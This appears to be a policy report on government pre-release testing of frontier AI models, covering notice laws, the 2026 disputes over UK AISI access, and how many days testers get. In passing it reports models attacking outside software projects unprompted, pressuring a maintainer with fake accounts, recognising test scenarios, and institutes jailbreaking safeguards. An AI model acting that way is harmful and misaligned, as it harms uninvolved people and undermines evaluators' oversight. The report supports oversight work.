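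Critics can also fairly call much of the existing law paperwork, because officials can't use a Model Report to look for an ability that the company missed. Still, the EU Code requires signatories to complete the assessment before release, so an earlier deadline would cause little delay. If signatories had to send the interim report two weeks before launch, and officials needed five days to read it and brief a minister, the minister would have nine days to act. A company would lose time only if it had planned to finish its assessment in those last two weeks.

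A minimum notice period also needs a penalty large enough to deter companies from breaking it. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum EU fine is €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company of that size might well pay to launch a week before a rival.

The table below lists the main duties. Those marked "bill" were not in force in December 2026, and Britain has no equivalent.

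| Instrument | Recipient | Content | Deadline | Maximum penalty, unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | AI Office | Framework | Five business days after the company finalises it, so about a week before release at the latest | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act |
| | AI Office | Model Report | At release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Same |
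| | AI Office and national authorities | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's role | Same |
| California SB 53 | Public | Transparency report | Before or at release | $1 million per violation |
| | Office of Emergency Services | Internal-use risk summaries; incidents | Every three months; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Same |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Public; state office for incidents | Transparency report; incidents | Before or at release; 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
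| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Public; Commerce Department | Transparency report; assessor's reports; incidents | Before or at release; at least every six months; 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day |
| Secure AI Development Act (bill) | NSA | Weights and software to run the model | At least 21 days before release | Minimum of $100,000 a day |
| S. 2938 (bill) | Energy Department | Participation in federal testing | Before release | $1 million a day |

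## Who decides whether and when testers get the model

No law in force requires developers to give testers a working model before launch, so developers decide whether and when to do so. In September 2026 the US government also intervened, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lost early access to several new American models. Two earlier disputes, in 2024 and 2025, involved only Britain and the companies.

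### The first requests, 2024

In February 2024, a few months after the Bletchley summit, the Financial Times reported that AI companies wanted the British government to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take, and what would happen if the testers found a risk. The government replied that testing was already under way and that it expected companies to deal with any risks before launch.

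On 26 April Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let the institute test a model before release. Its sources said that OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models and had given the institute no access to them. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without an early test by the institute. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company was working with the institute on how to run such tests, but that they were very difficult to put into practice. Google DeepMind, based in London, had come closest to keeping the Bletchley promise by letting the institute test its strongest Gemini models before opening them fully to the public.

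The American companies also worried that if they gave Britain early access, other governments might ask for the same. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in June 2024, eight weeks after the Politico report, that it had given Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the British institute before release and that the institute had shared its results with its American counterpart. The practical difficulties Clark described were probably real, but a willing company could evidently solve them in a couple of months. Britain had gained no new power in the meantime and still could not make Meta do the same.

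### Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and labelled it "experimental", although paying subscribers could use it from the first day. Google published its first safety document on the model 22 days later. When TechCrunch asked about the missing document in early April, a Google executive said the company considered the release experimental and would publish the document once the model was generally available.

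In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The commitments, which Google signed at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, included being open about how governments and other outsiders took part in testing. The company answered that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the British institute. But it told TIME that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release on 25 March.

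So both sides accepted that the institute got the model after customers did, but they disagreed about whether that mattered. Google did not declare the model generally available until 17 June, and a company that counts from that date can describe a test in April or May as early. The label makes no difference to a minister, because criminals with a subscription could have used the model from March, before any warning from the institute would have reached ministers.

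Google DeepMind was the most cooperative company in 2024, but a year later it was the one that gave testers its model late. A company's past cooperation is therefore a poor guide to what it will do at its next launch.

### Mythos 5.1, September 2026

Anthropic released its newest model at the start of September 2026 in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards (*System Card*, 1 September 2026). Fable is for general use and has filters that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic described the pair as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

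The British institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported the same. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and inside the institute.

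The institute could in principle test Fable 5.1 once it was public, but it was a poor substitute because testers could learn much more about its filters than about the model behind them. The filters would block many of the hacking and biology tasks that the institute uses to measure a model's abilities, and Anthropic had deliberately set them to block some harmless requests too.

Anthropic gave no reason for the decision. Some suspected a link to the institute's discovery in July that models in its cyber tests had acted against real people uninvolved in the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and set up fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). A developer might hold back its next model after that because the finding was embarrassing or because the institute's test environment had failed to contain the last one.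 But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not connect the two events.

Lack of time is not a convincing explanation either, because Anthropic had managed to support at least one outside tester. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, had examined Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research. Anthropic's launch announcement contained a better clue. The company described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

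### The American request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

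A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and the developers were American. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. Henry de Zoete, the director of the institute, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model.

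The request fits Executive Order 14409, under which the government sees a model before "other trusted partners". If the British institute is one of those partners, which was still unclear in August, officials were asking companies to follow a sequence the president had already approved. A company could have refused, but that would have carried some risk, because the US government had made Anthropic suspend a model in June.

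The testing of GPT-6 Astra seems at odds with a policy covering every frontier model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that the institute ran before the model's public release, with the model's cyber filters turned off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, already has two sections on the institute's evaluations. OpenAI may have followed the policy by waiting until American officials had finished before giving the institute the model, or the White House may have begun to insist on testing first only around the time Astra came out. OpenAI and the two governments have not published the dates that would show which happened.

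The same uncertainty applies to why Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) wrote that the White House's instruction came in September and prompted the restriction. If so, the instruction must have reached Anthropic at the very start of the month, more than three weeks before anyone reported it. Politico wrote more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request. These reports and the wording of Anthropic's announcement make American pressure the most likely cause, though nobody at the company has confirmed it.

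American officials could reasonably want a head start on repairs, because a tester who has a model without its filters can find out which common programs it can break into, and American hospitals and banks run many of those programs. But keeping the model from the institute would have protected those hospitals and banks very little. A set of American organisations already had Mythos 5.1, and the public had the same model behind stronger filters. Giving it to one allied government body as well would have added little to the danger of a leak.

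The request also had a drawback for Washington. The British institute has a much larger budget than its American counterpart and has shared results with it since 2024. If the British testers start late, American officials may have to decide on a response without the British findings. Letting both institutes test at once would have kept those findings available, and officials could still have asked the British not to pass on details of unrepaired flaws.

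### The reversal, and which models Britain has tested since

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters. Butcher, relying on the Telegraph, attributed the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and wrote that the institute could again see unreleased models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

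The reports did not make clear whether Britain may now test at the same time as the United States or only afterwards. They also did not mention a written promise, so the White House could presumably make the same request again before the next launch.

Access resumed in November for at least one model. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, and the testers worked on it without its cyber safeguards between 10 and 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

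The evidence for Anthropic is less direct. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed their system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which covers a section on testing by the British institute. Results that appear in a system card so soon after launch almost certainly come from tests run before it. There is no similar public evidence that the institute has received a new Google model since October.

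| Model | Released or announced | British access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | No, by Google's account |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | Early September 2026 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly not |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Very probably |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Yes |

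The entries for 22 September are based on Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which counted Anthropic's refusal as the company's second in a month. Neither company replied to Kelly's request for confirmation.

About 40 days passed between the Mythos 5.1 system card and the reversal of the American request, and 17 between the first report of the request and the report of its reversal. In those 40 days, the two companies launched at least four models that the institute apparently did not see in advance. At that pace, a dispute of only a few weeks can deprive ministers of an early look at most of a season's new models.

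### Why developers hand models over late

Developers gain something from an official test, and they also have several reasons to keep it short.

AI companies compete over launch dates. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A company that had promised testers another two weeks would have had to break that promise to match its rival's date. It may also prefer not to tell outsiders when it plans to launch, because the date is valuable to competitors.

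Leaks are a related worry. Each additional person with access could describe the model to a journalist or lose a password. Theft of the model would be far worse. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told the Guardian in October that the AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, companies have reason to be careful about adding users, though they can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own computers and giving the institute remote access. The institute's July incident gave developers a different worry, that a model might escape from the tester's systems and attack someone. The institute has since done extensive work on containment and monitoring, and two companies evidently trusted it with new models in November.

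Testers want a version of the model that is both early and stable, but developers often adjust a model's training and filters until shortly before launch. Suppose a developer finishes a model on the 24th of the month and plans to launch it on the 30th. Testers who get access on the 1st have 29 days with a version that will change, but if the developer waits for the final version, they have six. The developer's engineers control when testers get access and when the model is final, and testers usually learn of a change only if someone tells them.

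Replacing the model partway through can spoil a test. The institute's hardest simulated company network, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours. If OpenAI had replaced the model after the sixth run, the institute would have had two small samples from different models, and would have struggled to tell whether a change in the results came from the new version or from luck. Testers also can't wait until access arrives to start five months of building, so it helps them a lot to know weeks ahead when they will get a model, even if the developer can't bring the date forward.

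Staff time matters more than it may seem, because the engineers preparing the launch also have to create the testers' accounts, switch off the filters and answer questions. The burden grows with each government that asks for access. Clegg complained about this in 2024, and his complaint is fair if every country wants to run its own version of the same test.

But testing can also help the developer's reputation. A company that cites a government institute in its system card has better evidence than its own assurances, and the institute may confirm a judgement the company has already made. In December, for example, the British testers supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

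An official test can also bring the company bad publicity. On 28 September the institute published its finding that GPT-6 Astra had carried out full attacks on simulated outside software projects in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The institute had asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI still gave the institute its next Astra model six weeks later. This is some evidence against the fear that a single harsh report will end an institute's access, though one case doesn't prove that companies will tolerate bad publicity.

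Most of the reputational benefit comes from having had the test at all. Few customers will check whether it lasted four days or 24. The company's position can be written as

**net benefit = value of an official test − (cost of a day's delay × days of delay)**

where the days of delay are those that testing adds to the company's own schedule. If the company needs seven days for its final checks anyway, the testers can work alongside it for seven days without delaying anything. A window of 20 days with the final version would delay the launch by 13. A company weighing only these costs would therefore offer about a week, however much the institute might find in the other 13 days. It would offer more if the institute refused to lend its name to shorter tests, but an institute that refused would risk seeing nothing.

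The formula leaves out goodwill and real concern about danger, and both exist. OpenAI held back Astra for several weeks under its own safety policy, but the company still decided how long the delay should last.

### Countries that need two consents

Britain comes close to having no leading developer of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American, and the other companies whose models the institute most wants to see are based in the United States. Any government in this position needs the developer to agree and the developer's home government not to object. As happened in September, the home government's refusal can prevent access even when the developer has been willing for two years.

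Even when both governments have agreed to a test, a home government can seriously delay another government's warning by testing the model first. Suppose a near-final version is ready 35 days before general release, and the British institute needs ten days for set-up, testing, analysis and briefing. If the institute starts at once, ministers have 25 days to act before release. If American officials first use the model alone for 30 days, the institute has only five days left before release, and ministers hear of any danger five days after it.

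Other countries have had less access than Britain. Japan set up its AI institute in February 2024, Singapore named one that May, and Canada launched its own in November. Much of their shared work has been on models already released. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint exercise on Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, four months after its release. Japan and Canada took part in a later exercise on released models from Mistral and Google. These exercises came too late to give a warning before launch, but they taught the institutes how to compare results across languages and test set-ups, which should save time when a new model arrives.

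Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's institute in October 2025, mainly to collaborate on evaluation methods. There is no public record of Japan, Singapore or Canada running early tests comparable to Britain's. Their institutes would have been excluded in September too, because Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. The reported reversal concerned Britain, and it is unclear whether the White House would be as willing to let a developer share an unreleased model with Japan or Canada.

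Such a government still has a few options. It can test open-weight models without permission, but only after release. It can ask Britain or the United States for their findings, which costs less than building a large institute, but the findings may be confidential, and its ministers would see them only after another government had. Or it can make early access a condition of selling in its market, as the EU could if it changed the deadlines in its Code. If a small country tried this, the developer might launch there late or not at all. An EU or British law would also bind only the company, not the US government. If the White House asked an American developer to wait when European law required it to share a model, the company would have to choose between them, probably a few days before launch.

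## How many days testers have had, model by model

Outsiders rarely learn how long a government test lasted, even when the developer and the governments concerned agree to it. Of 16 frontier model launches between October 2024 and November 2026, only two allow even a rough estimate of how long a government institute had to test the model. Britain's AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for at least seven days before OpenAI launched it, and probably had GPT-6 Astra for no more than 27 days. In four other cases, AISI reportedly got no access before launch. For the remaining ten, it is not established when government access began.

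British ministers keep the dates private as a matter of policy. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a written question in Parliament from January 2026 about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before deployment, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". Secrecy protects a developer's plans before launch, but its purpose is less clear once the model is on sale.

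### Which days to count

The length of a testing window depends on which model version starts the count and which release ends it. Suppose an institute gets an early checkpoint on 1 March and the final version on 20 March. Trusted partners then receive the model on 27 March, and general release follows on 9 April.

| Testers' access | Days until partners get the model | Days until general release |
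|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint, 1 March | 26 | 39 |
| Final version, 20 March | 7 | 20 |

The developer could truthfully announce 39 days of early access, although the institute had only a week with the final version before outsiders began using it.

Claude Mythos Preview shows why it matters which version testers receive. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes tests of an early checkpoint. AISI received a newer checkpoint only after publishing those results, as it explained in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer checkpoint completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier one. It also completed a second simulation that the earlier one had failed. Ten attempts are too few to rule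 out luck, but AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change its estimates.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic also gave its partners the newer checkpoint. If they had it from launch day, AISI got the version in actual use after they did and had no days to test it before launch. AISI had longer with the early checkpoint, but the date it got access is not public.

Mythos Preview also has no general release to count to, because Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of cyber defenders and software infrastructure providers. The public first got a model of that class 63 days later, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic also gave Fable 5, which is newer than Mythos Preview, to a few trusted partners without the relevant filters, under the name Mythos 5. An official worried about misuse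 of the unfiltered model should therefore count to the day partners received Mythos 5.

The count should stop at the first release even if the developer later withdraws the model. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an unofficial archive page, records that Anthropic suspended both forms on 12 June after an American export-control directive. Anthropic had restored Fable 5 by early July, according to Quartz (2026). Customers had used the model for three days before the suspension, so a test during the suspension would not have been a test before release.

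A label such as "experimental" should not change the end date either. Counting until Google declared Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available would add 84 days.

### Working out a missing date

The count of testing days should start only when testers can use the model. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "previewed our plans and the models’ capabilities" to the American government before the model's limited release. Officials may have used the model themselves, or they may only have seen OpenAI's results, so the statement doesn't establish whether they had a testing period or when it began.

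If testers ran an experiment on a known date, their access window lasted at least from that date to launch. AISI worked on GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November, so the window was at least seven days. AISI may have had the model earlier and spent the extra time on set-up.

A developer's statement that testing is still to come can set an upper limit on how long testers had. On 7 August, 27 days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "will work with relevant government agencies" to test the model. The future tense suggests that those tests had not begun, although an agency could already have had an early checkpoint. The testing time may have been much shorter than 27 days. According to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card, AISI produced one set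 of results in "a limited amount of testing time" and could not complete some of the tests it had planned.

The date of an institute's public report sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for how many days testers had. AISI's *Blog* lists joint British and American reports on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, 28 days after the model's release, and on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, 13 days after its release. Both reports describe tests before deployment, which could have started one week before release or two months before.

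The kind of access matters as well as the date. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave AISI "helpful-only" variants of GPT-5, which have reduced safeguards, and let it read the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse. Testers may learn more about dangerous abilities from five days with a helpful-only version than from ten days with the ordinary one.

### The table

In the table, "stated" means a named source gives the fact, and "inferred" means it follows from other dates. All the release dates are stated. "Not established" means the source in that row is not enough to determine the date, though the developer may have published it elsewhere. Each count of days ends at the first release outside the developer and its testers, unless otherwise noted.

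| Model | Government tester | First access | Version supplied | Release | Days between | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | UK and US | Not established | Not established | General: 22 October 2024 | Not established | AISI |
| o1 | UK and US | Not established | Not established | General: 5 December 2024 | Not established | AISI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | UK | After release (stated) | Not established | Subscribers: 25 March 2025; "generally available": 17 June | Below 0 (inferred) | Google, to TIME |
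| Claude Opus 4 | UK and US | Not established | Not established | General: 22 May 2025 | Not established | Anthropic |
| GPT-5 | UK | Not established | Included helpful-only variants (stated) | General: 7 August 2025 | Not established | Burges Salmon |
| Gemini 3 | UK | Not established | Not established | General: 18 November 2025 | Not established | Parallel Parliament |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK | Not established | Pre-release snapshot (stated) | General: 24 November 2025 | Not established | AISI |
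| Claude Mythos Preview | UK | Early checkpoint: before release; newer one: after 7 April (inferred) | Two checkpoints (stated) | Partners: 7 April 2026; no general release | Early: not established; newer: 0 or less, if partners had it from launch (inferred) | AISI |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | UK (inferred) | Not established | Not established | General, as Fable 5: 9 June 2026 | Not established | Axios |
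| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | Not established | Not established | Partners: 26 June 2026; general: 9 July | Not established | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | UK | None before release (reported) | None | Early September 2026 | 0 | Ticong |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK and US | Probably after 7 August (inferred) | UK: cyber filters off (stated) | Limited: 3 September 2026; paying users: within days | Probably 27 at most (inferred) | OpenAI |
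| Claude Opus 5.5 | UK | None before release (reported) | None | General: 22 September 2026 | 0 | Kelly |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | UK | None before release (reported) | None | General: 22 September 2026 | 0 | Kelly |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | UK | Not established | Not established | 9 November 2026 | Not established | Mowshowitz |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK | 10 November or earlier (inferred) | Cyber safeguards off (stated) | 17 November 2026 | At least 7 (inferred) | Constantin |

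British access to Mythos 5 is inferred from September press reports that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Counting to general release would add 13 days to any testing window for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only a few for GPT-6 Astra, because paying ChatGPT users were due to get that model within days after the first organisations did.

### What the figures show

The two testing periods that can be estimated were for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, both in the second half of 2026. One estimate is a minimum and the other a probable maximum, so it is unclear which model AISI had more time to test.

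Seven rows contain a figure of some kind. Five of those are zero or less, and the median is zero. One of the five, for Mythos Preview, covers only the newer checkpoint. The median is a poor guide to a typical launch because the rows with figures overstate how often testers get nothing. Newspapers report when a company keeps a model from testers, but a test that goes smoothly may leave no public trace except a few paragraphs in a system card.

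AISI's recorded tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ended on 13 November, four days before launch. If analysis and briefing took another two days, a minister would have had two days to act. That is enough time to ask OpenAI for a delay but not to repair hospital networks.

Some testing periods have probably been longer. AISI tested GPT-5 in repeated rounds of attack and repair and found more than a dozen weaknesses, all of which OpenAI fixed before release, according to CEPA, a think tank. That much work would be hard to fit into three or four days. But AISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product, as part of the same effort, so some of the rounds may not have involved GPT-5. Repairs can also be quick. When the US institute found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day, Burges Salmon notes.

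Claude Fable 5.2 came out 29 days after the first report that the US government had dropped its request that companies keep new models from AISI. If Anthropic waited for that change, AISI had the model for about four weeks at most. But the request allowed companies to share a model once American officials had tested it, so access could have begun earlier.

The table can't show whether testing windows have grown or shrunk since 2024, because none of the 2024 and 2025 tests before release has an established start date. AISI had begun such tests by February 2024, and said that May that it had tested a frontier model before deployment, but didn't name it. By December 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, but that total, like the American centre's 40 evaluations, includes models that were already public, so it isn't a count of testing windows.

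The table doesn't support firm comparisons between developers either. Anthropic has the most rows, but none gives a start date for a test before release. Google has one late test and one early test of unknown length. Meta and xAI do not appear because there is no public date on which either gave a government institute an unreleased model. CEPA lists only OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having shared models with AISI before deployment. xAI signed its agreement with the American centre only in May 2026, and any tests since then may be confidential.

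American testing is less well documented than British testing. The White House reportedly asked to test new models before Britain did, but that doesn't establish when American tests of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna began, or whether they had finished by launch day.

### Private testers as a check

Developers also give models to private testers before release, and sometimes publish how long the testers had. These figures can show whether a government window of about a week is plausible. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the safety lab Apollo Research tested the model for three days. Apollo had a near-final version and could read the model's reasoning for two of those days.

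OpenAI published the length of Apollo's test but not of AISI's, though both were part of the same launch. Apollo had three days, and AISI had at least seven with the next Astra model. These figures make it believable that AISI had only a few days with the first one, but they don't prove it. Apollo was looking for deception and sabotage, while AISI also ran cyber tests and several others, so AISI may have needed longer access.

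Testers can run a large experiment in a short window. Apollo was able to run one of its scenarios 30,000 times because OpenAI let it send many requests at once. But Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as strong evidence of how the model would act in ordinary use, because the model often identified the scenarios as tests and the testing time was limited.

Some evidence suggests that private testers used to get much longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, after allowing several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. This is consistent with GPT-4's release more than six months after its training ended. The newspaper relied on unnamed people. GPT-4 also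 came out before either government had an institute, so the reported decline doesn't show that government access declined.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get little time, limited access to the model and limited information about it, all of which can make their results less reliable. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means, so a developer can argue that it has met the standard whether it offers three days or 30.

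## What can be tested in days and what needs weeks

Whether three days or 30 is enough depends on what the testers are trying to find out. They can put a large set of questions to a new model in a few days, but a study of how much the model helps human volunteers takes weeks. An institute with little time has to leave some tests out, so a report that it found nothing alarming means little unless the reader knows which tests it ran.

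### The steps of a test

Testers start by connecting the model to their own software and checking that it receives tasks properly and returns complete answers. The British institute tries to do as much of its other work as possible before this step. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, its staff have by then designed and reviewed their experiments and drafted a report that covers the methods and the kind of claims the results might support.

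Automated question sets are the quickest tests. A program puts the questions to the model, and another model grades the answers using a marking scheme experts wrote. Human experts also score answers so that AISI can calibrate the automatic grader.

Agent tasks test whether the model can actually do something, rather than only describe it. The testers' software gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a command line. The model reasons about the problem and proposes an action, then the software carries it out on an isolated computer and returns the result. This repeats until the model succeeds or reaches a set limit. In many hacking tasks, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, so that a program can check whether the model has succeeded.

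Experts then try to draw out abilities that the first attempts missed, a step testers call elicitation. They rewrite prompts, improve tools, let the model work for longer or train it further on similar tasks. This takes staff time because someone has to read what the model did and work out why it failed. Specialists in fields such as biology also work with the model by hand, but they usually try each scenario only once.

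Staff test the safeguards by trying to make the model answer requests it should refuse. They may find a weakness in less than a day. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a way past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but could not verify the final configuration. Confirming a fix requires another test on the version that customers will get.

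The slowest step is human studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. AISI uses these studies to decide what level of ability should cause concern, then uses automated tests to track that level. An institute can therefore run the slow study on a model that is already on sale and apply the results when it has only a week to test a new model before release.

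Finally, staff analyse the results, check them for errors and show the developer their findings. AISI groups the tests into three tiers, from light to elevated, and gives a time for each. The table combines those times, taking into account which steps can overlap.

| Step | Time, according to AISI | What can run at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the model | No figure | Preparation that doesn't need the model |
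| Automated question sets and agent tasks | A few days; one to two weeks with checks and reporting | Each other, and most expert work |
| Expert elicitation, new attacks on safeguards, some expert probing | One to two weeks | Automated tests |
| Full expert probing and human studies | Several weeks | All the other tests |
| Analysis | No separate figure | Later runs of the same tests |
| Developer's check of the draft | No figure | Little, because the draft has to exist first |

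For the light tier, checking and reporting can take longer than the tests. If the tests take three days and the whole process takes ten, staff spend a week checking the results and writing them up. An institute with a seven-day window before launch could finish the tests in time but not the report.

AISI planned to move up a tier only when the previous one produced a worrying or surprising result. Suppose the tiers take three days, ten days and three weeks. Running them one after another would take 34 days, which is longer than the longest review under Executive Order 14409. Starting all three at once would take 21 days, but the institute's specialists would spend much of their time on models that turn out to be unremarkable. A good forecast from the developer would help the institute choose which models to test at all three tiers from the first day.

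The step-by-step plan also depends on the quick tests being sensitive enough. If a quick test misses a danger, nobody orders the slower test that would have found it. AISI acknowledged that it did not yet know how often this would happen, and described the tiers as an ideal it was still working towards.

### The joint tests of late 2024

In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Their technical report on the Claude model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), describes how they used their "limited period of access". Staff first ran early versions of the tests on practice tasks and checked the results for problems that might have made the model look weaker than it was. They then fixed the prompts and test environments, ran the full set, and reviewed and wrote up the results. They found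 and corrected a few bugs in the main tasks only at that last stage.

Each institute ran its own tests of the model's safeguards and of its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They compared the model with three already available: the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. If a new model does no better than one the public has used for months, it probably adds little danger. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives the main scores.

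| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" level challenges, from a set of 47 | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models, where 100% matches the best human result | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

The American hacking scores differ by a single challenge out of 40. The institutes measured uncertainty with the standard error, which is the spread of the scores on individual tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks:

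**standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of tasks)**

If each of the 40 challenges counts as solved or unsolved, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, nearly three times the gap between the two models. Halving the standard error would take four times as many challenges, which testers have to build or collect before testing begins.

Tools made a large difference to the biology results. Without outside tools, the model scored well below human experts on every kind of question the American institute tried except reading tables. When staff gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts and the comparison models on questions about DNA and protein sequences. If the institute had run out of time before adding the software, its report would have described the model as much worse than an expert at interpreting DNA.

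The American institute got past the safeguards in most cases with publicly available attacks, and the British institute, which also used its own attacks, could routinely get past them.

The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the launch and published them four weeks after it. They called the findings preliminary. They had tested a pre-release version, and an updated one might have behaved differently. They also expected ordinary users to find more effective ways of using the model or bypassing its safeguards than staff had found in the time available. Both institutes planned longer tests after the launch.

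The o1 test followed in December. It covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but not safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). A minister would have needed another source to learn how easily criminals could get past o1's refusals.

### Simulated company networks, 2026

By 2026 the best models could solve most of the short hacking challenges, and AISI relied more on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and take over. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

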